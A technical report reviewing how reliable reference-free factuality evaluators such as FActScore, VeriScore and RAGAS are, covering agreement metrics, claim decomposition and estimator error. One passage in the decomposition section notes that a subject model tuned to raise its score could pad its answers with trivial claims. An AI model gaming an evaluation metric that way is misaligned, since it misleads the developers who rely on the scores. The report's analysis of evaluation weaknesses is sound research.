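# Reliability of reference-free LLM evaluators for factual correctness: FActScore, FacTool, RAGAS and SelfCheckGPT

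## What these evaluators do and how their agreement with people is measured

A reference-free evaluator is a program that scores the factual correctness of a language model's answer without comparing it to a known correct answer, called a reference answer. Developers use such programs because they usually do not have reference answers. A company whose chatbot answers questions from its own documents can log thousands of questions in a week, but the log does not include the correct answers. Li, Liu and Gao (2024) point out in *GRAMMAR* that the public question sets researchers rely on cover general knowledge, whereas an in-house system has to answer questions about the company's own projects and employees.

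Paying people to check the answers is slow and expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, paid about $4 to have each short biography fact-checked by hand, because a text of 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 separate pieces of information. At that price, checking 6,500 biographies would cost $26,000, and evaluating each new model would mean paying again.

The four best-known methods date from 2023. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into short claims and checks each one against a fixed source such as Wikipedia. FacTool (Chern et al., 2023) gathers its own evidence for each claim with web search and other tools. RAGAS (Es et al., 2023) checks the claims in an answer against the passages that the system retrieved to write it. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) asks the same model the same question several more times and compares the results.

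A reference-free evaluator judges an answer without having a correct answer, written or checked in advance, to compare it with. It may still use documents, and of the four evaluators only SelfCheckGPT does without them. *Can We Catch the Elephant?* (Qi, He and Yuan, 2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction, saying that a reference-free method may read source documents but has no ground-truth text to match. Checking an answer about the year a bridge opened is nearly trivial if the developer already has "1932" on file. If the developer has only an encyclopaedia, a program must find the right passage and then decide whether it supports the claim, and it can fail at either step.

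An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade a text, usually makes that decision. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes LLM judges as the dominant way of scoring without references, with hundreds of documented production deployments. In fact-checking, the judge has a narrower task: it receives one claim and some evidence and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. This report calls that judge the verifier and the model that wrote the answer the subject model.

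Many of the systems that need checking use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds the passages in a document collection that best match the question, either by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. A language model then receives the question and the passages and writes the answer. Es and colleagues give two reasons for this design: a model has no information about events after its training, and even large models memorise rarely mentioned facts poorly.

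### Support, faithfulness and self-consistency

None of the four methods directly tests whether an answer is correct, meaning that it is true and answers the question. Es and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate "different proxies for correctness".

FActScore and FacTool test whether a trusted source, or the web, supports a text's claims. Support depends on the evidence used, so Min and colleagues define FActScore by whether a chosen source backs each claim, not whether the claim is universally true. RAGAS tests faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the system's own retrieved passages support. SelfCheckGPT tests self-consistency, on the premise that a model will repeat a fact it has learned across samples, while invented details will vary.

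Suppose a museum raised its admission price from 12 to 15 euros in January, but the old price list is still on its website. A visitor asks the museum's chatbot what a ticket costs. The search component retrieves the old list, and the model answers "12 euros". The retrieved page supports the only claim in the answer, so faithfulness is perfect. Ten more answers sampled using the same page also give 12 euros, so self-consistency is perfect too. A check against the current price list would show that the answer is wrong. A check against the open web could support or contradict it, depending on how many travel sites have copied the old price.

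The reverse also happens, as Qi and colleagues illustrate with a news passage that calls a Taylor Swift album *1988 (Taylor's Version)*. A summary that keeps the wrong year is faithful to the passage but false, and correcting the year to *1989* makes it true but unfaithful. These checks also don't detect irrelevant answers, however much evidence they use. A chatbot that responded to the question about ticket prices with accurately copied opening hours would pass all of them.

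Outdated pages are a common enough problem to have their own benchmarks. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built 96,124 questions from them. An outdated passage cut the models' scores by at least 20% even when the search also found the current one. The models tended to say they did not know when they had no relevant passage, but to give a confident wrong answer when they had an outdated one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same kind of effect in two Qwen models on a synthetic benchmark. Both studies tested only open-weight models, so the strongest current systems may make this mistake less often, but a faithfulness score cannot detect it when they do.

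### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To find out whether an evaluator works, researchers have people label a sample, run the evaluator on the same sample and compare the two. The simplest case is a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. The evaluator can then make a false acceptance, passing a wrong answer as correct, or a false rejection, failing a correct one. Precision is the share of accepted answers that really are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Write TP for the number of correct answers accepted, FP for false acceptances and FN for false rejections:

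$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

(This precision is a property of the evaluator. Factual precision, an unluckily similar name, is a property of an answer: the share of its claims that the evidence supports. It ignores whatever the answer leaves out.)

All of these figures should be interpreted relative to the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. If 20 of 100 answers are correct, an evaluator that accepts everything has 100% recall, because it misses no correct answers, but its precision is 20%, the same as the base rate. An evaluator that rejects everything agrees with the human labels on 80 of the 100 answers, even though it also does nothing to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

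The table below adds an evaluator with some skill, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It also shows both evaluators' results on a second set of 100 answers, of which 80 are correct.

| Evaluator | Correct answers per 100 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Raw agreement | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 20% | 100% | 33% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
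| Some skill | 20 | 43% | 90% | 58% | 74% | 80% | 0.42 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 80% | 100% | 89% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Some skill | 80 | 92% | 90% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 0.58 |

The skilled evaluator's precision rose from 43% on the first set to 92% on the second, although the evaluator itself did not change. On the second set, the evaluator that accepts everything reaches an F1 of 89%, about two points below the skilled evaluator.

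F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. If the task is to find wrong answers instead of correct ones, the accept-everything evaluator's F1 on the second set drops from 89% to 0, because it finds none. Min and colleagues compute F1 for finding unsupported claims, while Chern and colleagues compute it for finding factual ones, so their F1 scores can't be compared directly.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for a measure that avoids both problems. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the correct answers that the evaluator accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects. It does not move with the base rate, as the table shows. It also has a direct use. If a system's true share of correct answers is $x$, the evaluator will report

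$$y = a\,x + b\,(1-x)$$

where $a$ is the share of correct answers it accepts and $b$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. A true difference between two systems therefore shrinks by the factor $a-b$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the skilled evaluator the factor is 0.6, so a true gap of 60 points appears as 36. The argument does assume that the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rates on both systems. If one system writes in a style that fools the verifier more often, the formula no longer holds.

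Cohen's kappa takes a different route and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned "yes" and "no" at random while keeping their overall rates of each. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues ran 21 LLM judges, including frontier models of April 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the study excludes from raw agreement; with two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. On RewardBench, where each pair has one designated better answer, the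 average gap was about 10 points.

Kappa has also drawn criticism because it changes with the base rate, as the table shows. Collot and colleagues add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known.

### Scores, curves and levels

Some evaluators return a score, which must be compared with a threshold to give a verdict. A strict threshold tends to give high precision and low recall, and a loose one the opposite. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes the evaluator's performance in one number. For random scoring, this area equals the base rate of the class being detected. People labelled 27% of the sentences in Manakul and colleagues' data accurate, so random scoring scores about 27 out of 100 for detecting accurate sentences and about 73 for detecting inaccurate ones.

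Statisticians disagree about whether the precision-recall curve is the right one to use. The main alternative, the ROC curve, plots recall against the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC curves can look deceptively good when one label is much rarer than the other. Collot and colleagues prefer ROC because the base rate does not shift it. A developer who wants to know how many of the accepted answers are wrong needs precision, which depends on the base rate, while someone comparing evaluators across datasets needs a measure that does not change with it.

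For graded scores, researchers mostly report correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the evaluator's scores and the human scores follow a straight line. Spearman's uses only the ranks, and Kendall's is based on how many pairs of answers the evaluator and people put in the same order. None of them detects a constant error, so an evaluator that rates every answer 20 points higher than people do still correlates perfectly with them.

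The level of comparison matters at least as much as the choice of agreement coefficient. Claim-level agreement compares verdicts on single claims, and response-level agreement compares verdicts or scores on whole answers. Chern and colleagues count an answer to a knowledge question as false if any of its claims is false, which makes response-level agreement much harder to achieve than claim-level agreement. If its errors are independent, a verifier that is right on 95% of claims judges all ten claims in an answer correctly only about 60% of the time.

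System-level agreement compares averages. Let $x_{ij}$ be the evaluator's score and $z_{ij}$ the human score for system $i$ on question $j$, with $N$ systems and $M$ questions, and let $c$ be any correlation coefficient. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, write the system-level figure as

$$C_{\text{system}}=c\left(\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{j}x_{ij}\Big)_{i=1}^{N},\ \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{j}z_{ij}\Big)_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

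Averaging over claims first lets opposite errors cancel. Suppose a source supports 60 of a system's 100 claims. One verifier wrongly accepts 10 claims and makes no other mistake, so it judges 90 claims correctly but gives the system a score of 70%. Another wrongly accepts 15 and wrongly rejects 15, so it judges only 70 correctly but gives the correct score of 60%. Min and colleagues describe this trade-off and so report both kinds of figure. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews earlier studies of automatic metrics and notes a similar pattern, in which the metrics are better at evaluating systems than single sentences.

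High system-level agreement is also easier to get by chance, because a study usually compares few systems. With three systems, a random ranking matches the human ranking one time in six. Gao and colleagues compared 12 correlation measures on 32 automatic metrics and found that system-level grouping was the weakest at distinguishing better metrics from worse ones.

A judge's agreement with people can look very different on the same data depending on how it is measured. *ListQA* (2026), which tests a judge that has reference answers, reports 92.8% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.793 on 3,313 list items, and a Pearson correlation of 0.965 on the scores of whole answers.

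The human labels are uncertain. Min and colleagues hired fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test, and pairs of them agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the subject model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had two graduate students label 200 claims from the FActScore data, and the students agreed on 73%. A small model, gpt-5-nano, agreed with one student 76.5% of the time and with the other 77%. An evaluator can match only one of two opposite labels, so no evaluator could average more than 86.5% agreement with the two students on those 200 claims.

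## Splitting an answer into claims

FActScore, FacTool and RAGAS first use a language model to split an answer into claims, a step called decomposition. This sets where each claim begins and ends, which has to be settled before two people can agree or disagree about the claim. SelfCheckGPT can skip this step and work with whole sentences. Decomposition lets an answer with one wrong date get partial credit and shows the developer which part was wrong.

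FActScore, FacTool and RAGAS give the splitting model different instructions. In FActScore, the model receives the answer one sentence at a time and lists the independent facts in each. Each fact should be a short sentence with one piece of information, and worked examples in the prompt show how finely to split. In FacTool, each claim should be at most 15 words and make sense on its own, so the model has to replace "she" with a name. In RAGAS, the model writes one or more statements for each sentence, and the prompt doesn't specify how much each statement should contain.

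### How the split changes the score

Suppose a model writes: "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist born in Uppsala in 1921. She won the Berg Prize in 1958 for her work on polymers." (The chemist and the prize are made up.) A coarse split gives three claims: she was a Swedish chemist, she was born in Uppsala in 1921, and she won the Berg Prize in 1958 for her work on polymers. A fine split gives seven: she was Swedish, she was a chemist, she was born in Uppsala, she was born in 1921, she won the Berg Prize, she won it in 1958, and she won it for her work on polymers. The table shows the share of claims supported if the biography contains one mistake.

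| The mistake | Coarse split | Fine split |
|---|---|---|
| She won the prize in 1961, not 1958 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| She never won the prize | 2 of 3 (67%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The text is the same in all four cells. The coarse split gives a wrong year and an invented prize the same score. The fine split gives them different scores, but it counts the invented prize as three errors because two other claims depend on it. The instructions don't specify which split to use. With her name in place of "she", the prize sentence has 13 words, so FacTool's word limit would allow it as a single claim, and so would RAGAS's "one or more" wording.

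Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how the splitting method affects FActScore results. They applied seven methods to 6,000 biographies from Min and colleagues' data (12 models each writing about 500 people) and kept the rest of FActScore fixed. Across the methods, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

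Most of that gap comes from one bad splitter, which uses a grammatical parser to break up the text and a language model to turn the fragments into sentences. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil", and the original sentences supported only 86% of its claims. The six methods that prompt a language model to split the text gave overall scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. Scores for individual subject models varied more. GPT-4's score ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% across those six methods, and Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B swapped ranks when FActScore's prompt contained one fixed example instead of seven.

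The content of the examples seems to matter more than the wording of the instruction. Two differently worded instructions with the same examples produced identical splits of a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Wanner and colleagues wrote their own examples, following Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact states one property of a thing or one relation between things. Their prompt produced 43.5 claims per biography, compared with 32.6 for FActScore's.

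They judge a splitter by how many of its claims the original sentence supports, and their own prompt scores highest. This measure is doubtful because a splitter can raise the count by repeating information. FActScore's splitter tends to do this by building claims up cumulatively, as in "she won the Berg Prize", "she won the Berg Prize in 1958", "she won the Berg Prize in 1958 for her work on polymers". If only the year is wrong, two of these three claims fail, and the fine split's 86% drops to 71%.

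For *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three of the authors rated splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's claims covered the text as completely as those of the best rival methods, but scored close to zero for avoiding overlap. Some were trivial, such as the claim that a date is a date. A subject model tuned to raise its score could exploit this by padding its answers with easy claims.

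Splitters also add content that was not in the answer. When Wanner and colleagues dropped every claim that the original sentence did not support, the average score under FActScore's prompt rose from 35.3% to 38.0%. Some of that rise is probably an artefact, because the filter removed fewer than 3% of the claims, too few to raise the share of supported claims across all answers by that much. The filter may have removed every claim from some answers, most likely refusals, which the dataset includes.

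### Claims that lose their context

Splitting an answer one sentence at a time separates pronouns from the names they refer to. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore's method extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A web search for that sentence would not include Flaherty's name.

Restoring the name to a claim does not always make clear who the claim is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" can be supported by a page about another Ann Jansson, so it needs a description such as "the Swedish footballer".

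Too much description causes the opposite error. If the claim also mentions her birth date and her club, a page that confirms the main point but omits the birth date no longer supports it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore ask for the rewrite that the most documents would support. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of rewrites that make the claim's meaning clear on its own, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ the set of documents that fully support rewrite $m$, the best choice is

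$$m^*=\underset{m\in\mathcal{M}}{\arg\max}\ |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

No program can compute this directly, since nobody has the full set of documents. Their method approximates it with two prompts. The first has GPT-4 identify whether several people share the name and what kind of detail, such as profession or birth year, would tell them apart. The second adds that detail.

They tested it on 726 human-labelled claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict of "supported" counted as correct only if it was based on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic claims, 74.7% with their method and 76.2% with a simpler prompt that adds context freely. The overall figures overstate how well all the methods work, because about 84% of the claims were supported. On the unsupported claims, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 38.8% with their method, so the verifier still got most of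 them wrong. Their method also raised balanced accuracy from 50% to 60%. Context clearly helps here, but the verifier was a small model, and a current one might do better with either kind of claim.

In the same study, Gunjal and Durrett measured how often adding unnecessary detail to a claim causes errors. They generated evidence that supported the claim's core but not a detail imported from elsewhere in the answer. For instance, the evidence confirmed that an album came out in 2018 without mentioning that it was a compilation. Needless additions turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 1.7% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the prompt. At those rates, a biography with 40 claims would contain about one to four such errors.

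#### True claims, false portrait

An evaluator can also lose context when it combines the verdicts. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) includes a biographical paragraph in which Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer of that name was born in 1936, and the American football figure died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100%, even though it describes two men as one.

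Chiang and Lee's correction sorts the claims into groups before checking them. Two claims belong together if a reader would take them to be about the same person, and one person's Wikipedia page then has to support the whole group. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and gave the models retrieved passages that could mix those people up. Three annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models. After the correction, Llama-13b-chat's score fell from 94.8% to 78.4% and Tulu's from 91.9% to 83.2%, putting Tulu ahead. ChatGPT's fell from 98.3% to 92.1%.

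The names were deliberately ambiguous and the models are old, so the error should be smaller in everyday use. An automatic version of the correction used GPT-3.5 to do the grouping. Its scores for single biographies correlated at 0.75 with the human scores, but it lowered Llama's score by only 9 points, compared with 16 for the human correction.

Grouping by person does not help when the connection between two claims is false. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. If a splitter divides the sentence at "because", both halves pass. Explanations and legal or medical advice use words like "because", "unless" and "therefore" more than biographies do, so biographies are an easier test for a splitter.

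### Opinions and other things nobody can check

FActScore's splitter extracts every statement as a claim, which works fairly well for biographies because they are almost entirely factual. Answers to ordinary questions also contain advice, comparisons and jokes. Song and colleagues found claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" in the output of SAFE, a 2024 method that reuses FActScore's splitting prompt and checks the results by web search. A verifier will find no evidence for these and mark them unsupported, so the subject model loses points for statements that were not factual claims.

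VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each must describe a single event or state, together with the times, places and conditions needed to identify it. VeriScore splits one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it, one after it and any question to resolve pronouns. The number of claims extracted varied sensibly with the kind of text, with about two per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

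Three raters compared 120 pairs of claim lists and preferred VeriScore's list to SAFE's in 93% of their judgements. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Song and colleagues asked the raters to pick the list with the least uncheckable content, which VeriScore was designed to leave out. To save time and money, they also ran SAFE without its final relevance filter. The test did not measure whether VeriScore drops claims it should keep, but Magomere and colleagues found in blinded ratings that VeriScore's claims were about as complete as FActScore's.

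Search results may not settle a claim even if it is verifiable in principle. When Song and colleagues gave annotators 320 extracted claims with search results, the annotators could neither confirm nor refute 42% of the claims. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Redesigned claims

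VeriScore keeps a claim's conditions attached, so one wrong condition fails the whole claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) aims to keep the context without failing the whole claim for one error. Its example is the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore treats it as one claim. TriQua stores a core statement (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The verifier receives all the parts together and marks the wrong ones. The score is the share of distinct parts that are supported, so if only the year is wrong, this sentence scores two thirds.

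Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human labels on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data. They also tested RefChecker, an earlier method that reduces every claim to just a subject, relation and object. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, RefChecker's by 8.5 and VeriScore's by 9.0. The Pearson correlations were 0.893, 0.892 and 0.878. TriQua had the lowest average error with all five models tested, but RefChecker ranked the biographies better with three of them, and these differences are small for a sample of 157 texts.

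This test also favors methods that weight the text as FActScore does, because the human score is itself a share of FActScore's atomic claims. In an ablation, Liu and colleagues changed only the counting, scoring each core statement and its qualifiers as a single claim, and the average error rose from 8.2 to 9.2 points.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves most sentences whole. It draws a graph for each sentence, with the things the sentence mentions as points and a line between any two that it connects. If every point can be reached from every other in at most three steps, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise, it judges each connection separately, using the full sentence as context. Any connection it cannot settle becomes a new claim with a new search.

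The test used 5,020 labelled sentences, obtained by tracing human-labelled claims back to their source sentences. GPT-5.1 did the matching, and two people who checked 500 matches agreed with it 97.4% and 95.2% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third method all returned verdicts on 2,468 of the sentences. On these sentences, ElementCheck and VeriScore both had about 74% balanced accuracy in separating supported from unsupported. With three labels (supported, refuted, not enough evidence), ElementCheck scored 57% and VeriScore 52%.

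The graph itself probably accounts for little of the improvement. Choosing sentences by their graph beat simpler rules, including random choice, by less than one percentage point at an equal budget. The second search helped far more, raising balanced accuracy from 55% to 70% in a version without the graph rule.

Magomere and colleagues train the splitter instead of redesigning the claim. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 13,700 splits written by a much larger one. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward for correct formatting, for claims that another model rated well, and for splits that led a fixed verifier to the right verdict. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the claims are supported, and $\ell$ is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 otherwise, that last part of the reward is

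$$r=1-(\bar p-\ell)^2$$

The trained splitter reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts) of 71.75% over six test settings. The same base model scored 69.76% with VeriScore's prompt and 65.51% with FActScore's, which produced almost three times as many claims. More than half of the trained splitter's lead over VeriScore's prompt came from one set, long answers by Microsoft's Copilot, for which Magomere and colleagues took VeriScore's figure from an earlier study. With Magomere and colleagues' own prompt, the untrained base model reached 69.17%. Training improved on that only for biographies, the kind of text used in the splitter's reinforcement learning. On the two sets of whole chatbot answers, training did not raise macro-F1, and balanced accuracy stayed at about 56%. Training that rewarded only the verifier's success, without the quality ratings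 or the initial fine-tuning, made the splits coarser and lowered the score on one of those sets below the untrained model's.

### Splitting or judging the whole

A strong verifier does better without decomposition when a claim is short and the evidence is already available. Liu and colleagues tested this on ClearFacts, a collection of short but often complex claims that come with evidence. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, judging each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for decomposition with TriQua, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen model, the lead over TriQua grew to four points.

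This is partly because a split claim passes only if all its parts pass, so small error rates on the parts add up, as they do across the claims of a whole answer. The splitting methods did fall behind mostly by rejecting supported claims, though some of these apparent errors were due to flawed labels in the dataset.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests the natural remedy of showing the verifier the full claim again when it checks each part. This repaired the damage done by a splitter that forced every claim into six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how). With FActScore-style atomic claims, it only shifted the verifier's balance between accepting and rejecting.

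For long answers, the risk is splitting too little. Magomere and colleagues include a trained method that produces fewer than two claims per answer. On the Copilot answers, it accepted 94% of the supported ones but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Their own splitter, which produced about 31 claims per answer, accepted 61% of the supported answers and caught 50% of the unsupported ones. The two methods used different verifiers, so the split doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a long answer with one false sentence is mostly true, and a single search on the whole text is unlikely to find the page that contradicts that sentence.

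*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison, although its judges had a reference answer. Four models judged the same answers under two prompts of similar detail, one for a claim-by-claim check and one for an overall verdict. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers, Zhang built incomplete answers by keeping half of the reference's answers and labelled them "partially supported". The overall verdict was more accurate by 7 to 16 points with every judge. A list of the claims in an answer doesn't include what the answer omits. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, the claim-by-claim check was at least as accurate with all four judges and clearly better with two.

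A construction rule assigned those labels. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and changed nine from "partial" to "supported" because what they said was true. Against these hand labels, claim-by-claim judging came out ahead by one or two answers with each of the three judges compared. Sixty answers and one labeller are too few to establish which method is better, but the reversal fits the rest of the evidence that splitting is suited to checking whether what an answer says is true, but not whether it says enough.

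Developers should therefore split long, fact-heavy answers into claims that keep their names, dates and conditions, and leave a short answer whole if the evidence is already available. Answers that depend on reasoning from one sentence to the next also need a check of the whole text. Anyone comparing two systems should use the same splitter and prompt examples for both, since changing the splitter moved GPT-4's score by as much as five points on identical biographies.

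## Checking claims against a fixed knowledge source: FActScore

The FActScore of an answer is its factual precision, measured against one source that the developer chooses in advance. Min and colleagues write $\mathcal{A}_y$ for the set of claims in an answer $y$ and $\mathcal{C}$ for the source, so that

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[\,\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\,]$$

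The score of a subject model $\mathcal{M}$ is the average of $f$ over a set of prompts $\mathcal{X}$, leaving out those that the model declines to answer:

$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\big[f(\mathcal{M}_x)\ \big|\ \mathcal{M}_x\text{ responds}\big]$$

FActScore leaves out refusals, which favors cautious models. A model that answers 50 easy prompts and declines 50 hard ones is scored only on the easy half. Short answers have a similar advantage because they can stick to safe facts, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. Their released code also lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) turned that penalty off to compare methods of splitting answers into claims fairly.

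The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they nearly meet these conditions. Even so, about 70% of the disagreements between their annotators concerned claims that were open to interpretation. For example, people could disagree about whether Wikipedia supports the claim that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, because his article has "(inventor)" in its title, but he patented a metal detector decades after Alexander Graham Bell invented one.

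FActScore weights every claim equally, mostly for convenience. An answer that gets nine claims about a medicine's history right and its dose wrong scores 90%. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, point out that "attended MIT" gets no more credit than "attended a renowned university". The knowledge source can also contain contradictions. Wikipedia's article on the politician Tim Fischer, for example, gave the year he became an ambassador as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table.

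### Scores from human annotators

FActScore is the name of both a score that people produce by checking every claim and a program that estimates that score. Min and colleagues collected the human scores first. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, across five levels of fame and four world regions, and asked three commercial systems for a biography of each person. The systems were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which has a search engine. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then used English Wikipedia to label each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two annotators labelled each claim in a tenth of the data, and their agreement ranged from 88% for PerplexityAI to 96% for InstructGPT.

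In the human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Refusals account for part of ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT, since ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts and InstructGPT almost none. Counting each refusal as zero would cut that lead from 16 points to 8.

PerplexityAI's score looks low for a system that could have copied the right Wikipedia page. More than half of its lost points came from claims labelled irrelevant, which lower the score as much as unsupported claims do. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would be about 85%, compared with 65% for ChatGPT and 49% for InstructGPT.

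### The automatic estimator

The estimator also uses InstructGPT to split the text into claims. Min and colleagues tested four ways of checking them. In the simplest, the verifier receives only the claim and the question "True or False?", so its answer depends on what it learned in training.

In the second, a search component first finds the five passages most relevant to the claim, and the verifier receives both the claim and the passages. The search covers only the person's Wikipedia page, split into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The verdict is "True" or "False", depending on which word has the higher probability in the verifier's output. If a commercial model's probabilities are not available, the program looks for either word in its reply.

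The third method, nonparametric probability, hides one token of the claim at a time and uses a separate model to estimate how likely the hidden token is. This model fills gaps by looking up matching text in a corpus. The method accepts the claim if the average probability is above 0.3.

The fourth method is an ensemble that accepts a claim only if the second and third methods both do. This catches some errors caused by a verifier's biases. For example, the verifier accepted the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian even when given retrieved passages, apparently because of his name. The nonparametric method rejected the claim based on a passage calling him a Canadian architect.

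### What "under 2%" measures

Min and colleagues report that their estimator has an error rate below 2%. This is the difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and human scores for a whole subject model. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out, so the estimator may judge fewer than 98% of claims correctly.

The table below shows this error for each method, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high. It also shows each method's F1 score for finding unsupported claims, which measures how well it judges individual claims. The two verifiers are ChatGPT and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions.

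| Method | Error: InstructGPT | Error: ChatGPT | Error: PerplexityAI | F1: InstructGPT | F1: ChatGPT | F1: PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | +7.5 | −8.3 | −21.5 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| Reject everything | −42.5 | −58.3 | −71.5 | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Nonparametric probability | +14.8 | +13.7 | +1.4 | 70.0 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA, no context | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
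| LLaMA, retrieval | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA, ensemble | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, no context | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT, ensemble | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

The headline figure uses the best method for each subject model. The LLaMA ensemble has errors of 1.4 and 0.4 points on two of the models, and LLaMA with retrieval has an error of 0.1 on the third. No single method stays within 2 points on all three. Picking the best method for a new model would require the human score that the estimator is supposed to replace. With one method for all three models, the LLaMA ensemble has the lowest average error, at 3.9 points, and ChatGPT with retrieval averages 4.2.

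The LLaMA ensemble's small errors for InstructGPT and ChatGPT seem partly due to luck. Retrieval alone and nonparametric probability alone each gave these two models scores 14 to 17 points too high. The ensemble accepts a claim only when both methods do, which lowered the retrieval scores by about 16 points and happened to be the right amount. For PerplexityAI, each method alone was already within 1.4 points of the human score, and requiring both made the estimate 10 points too low.

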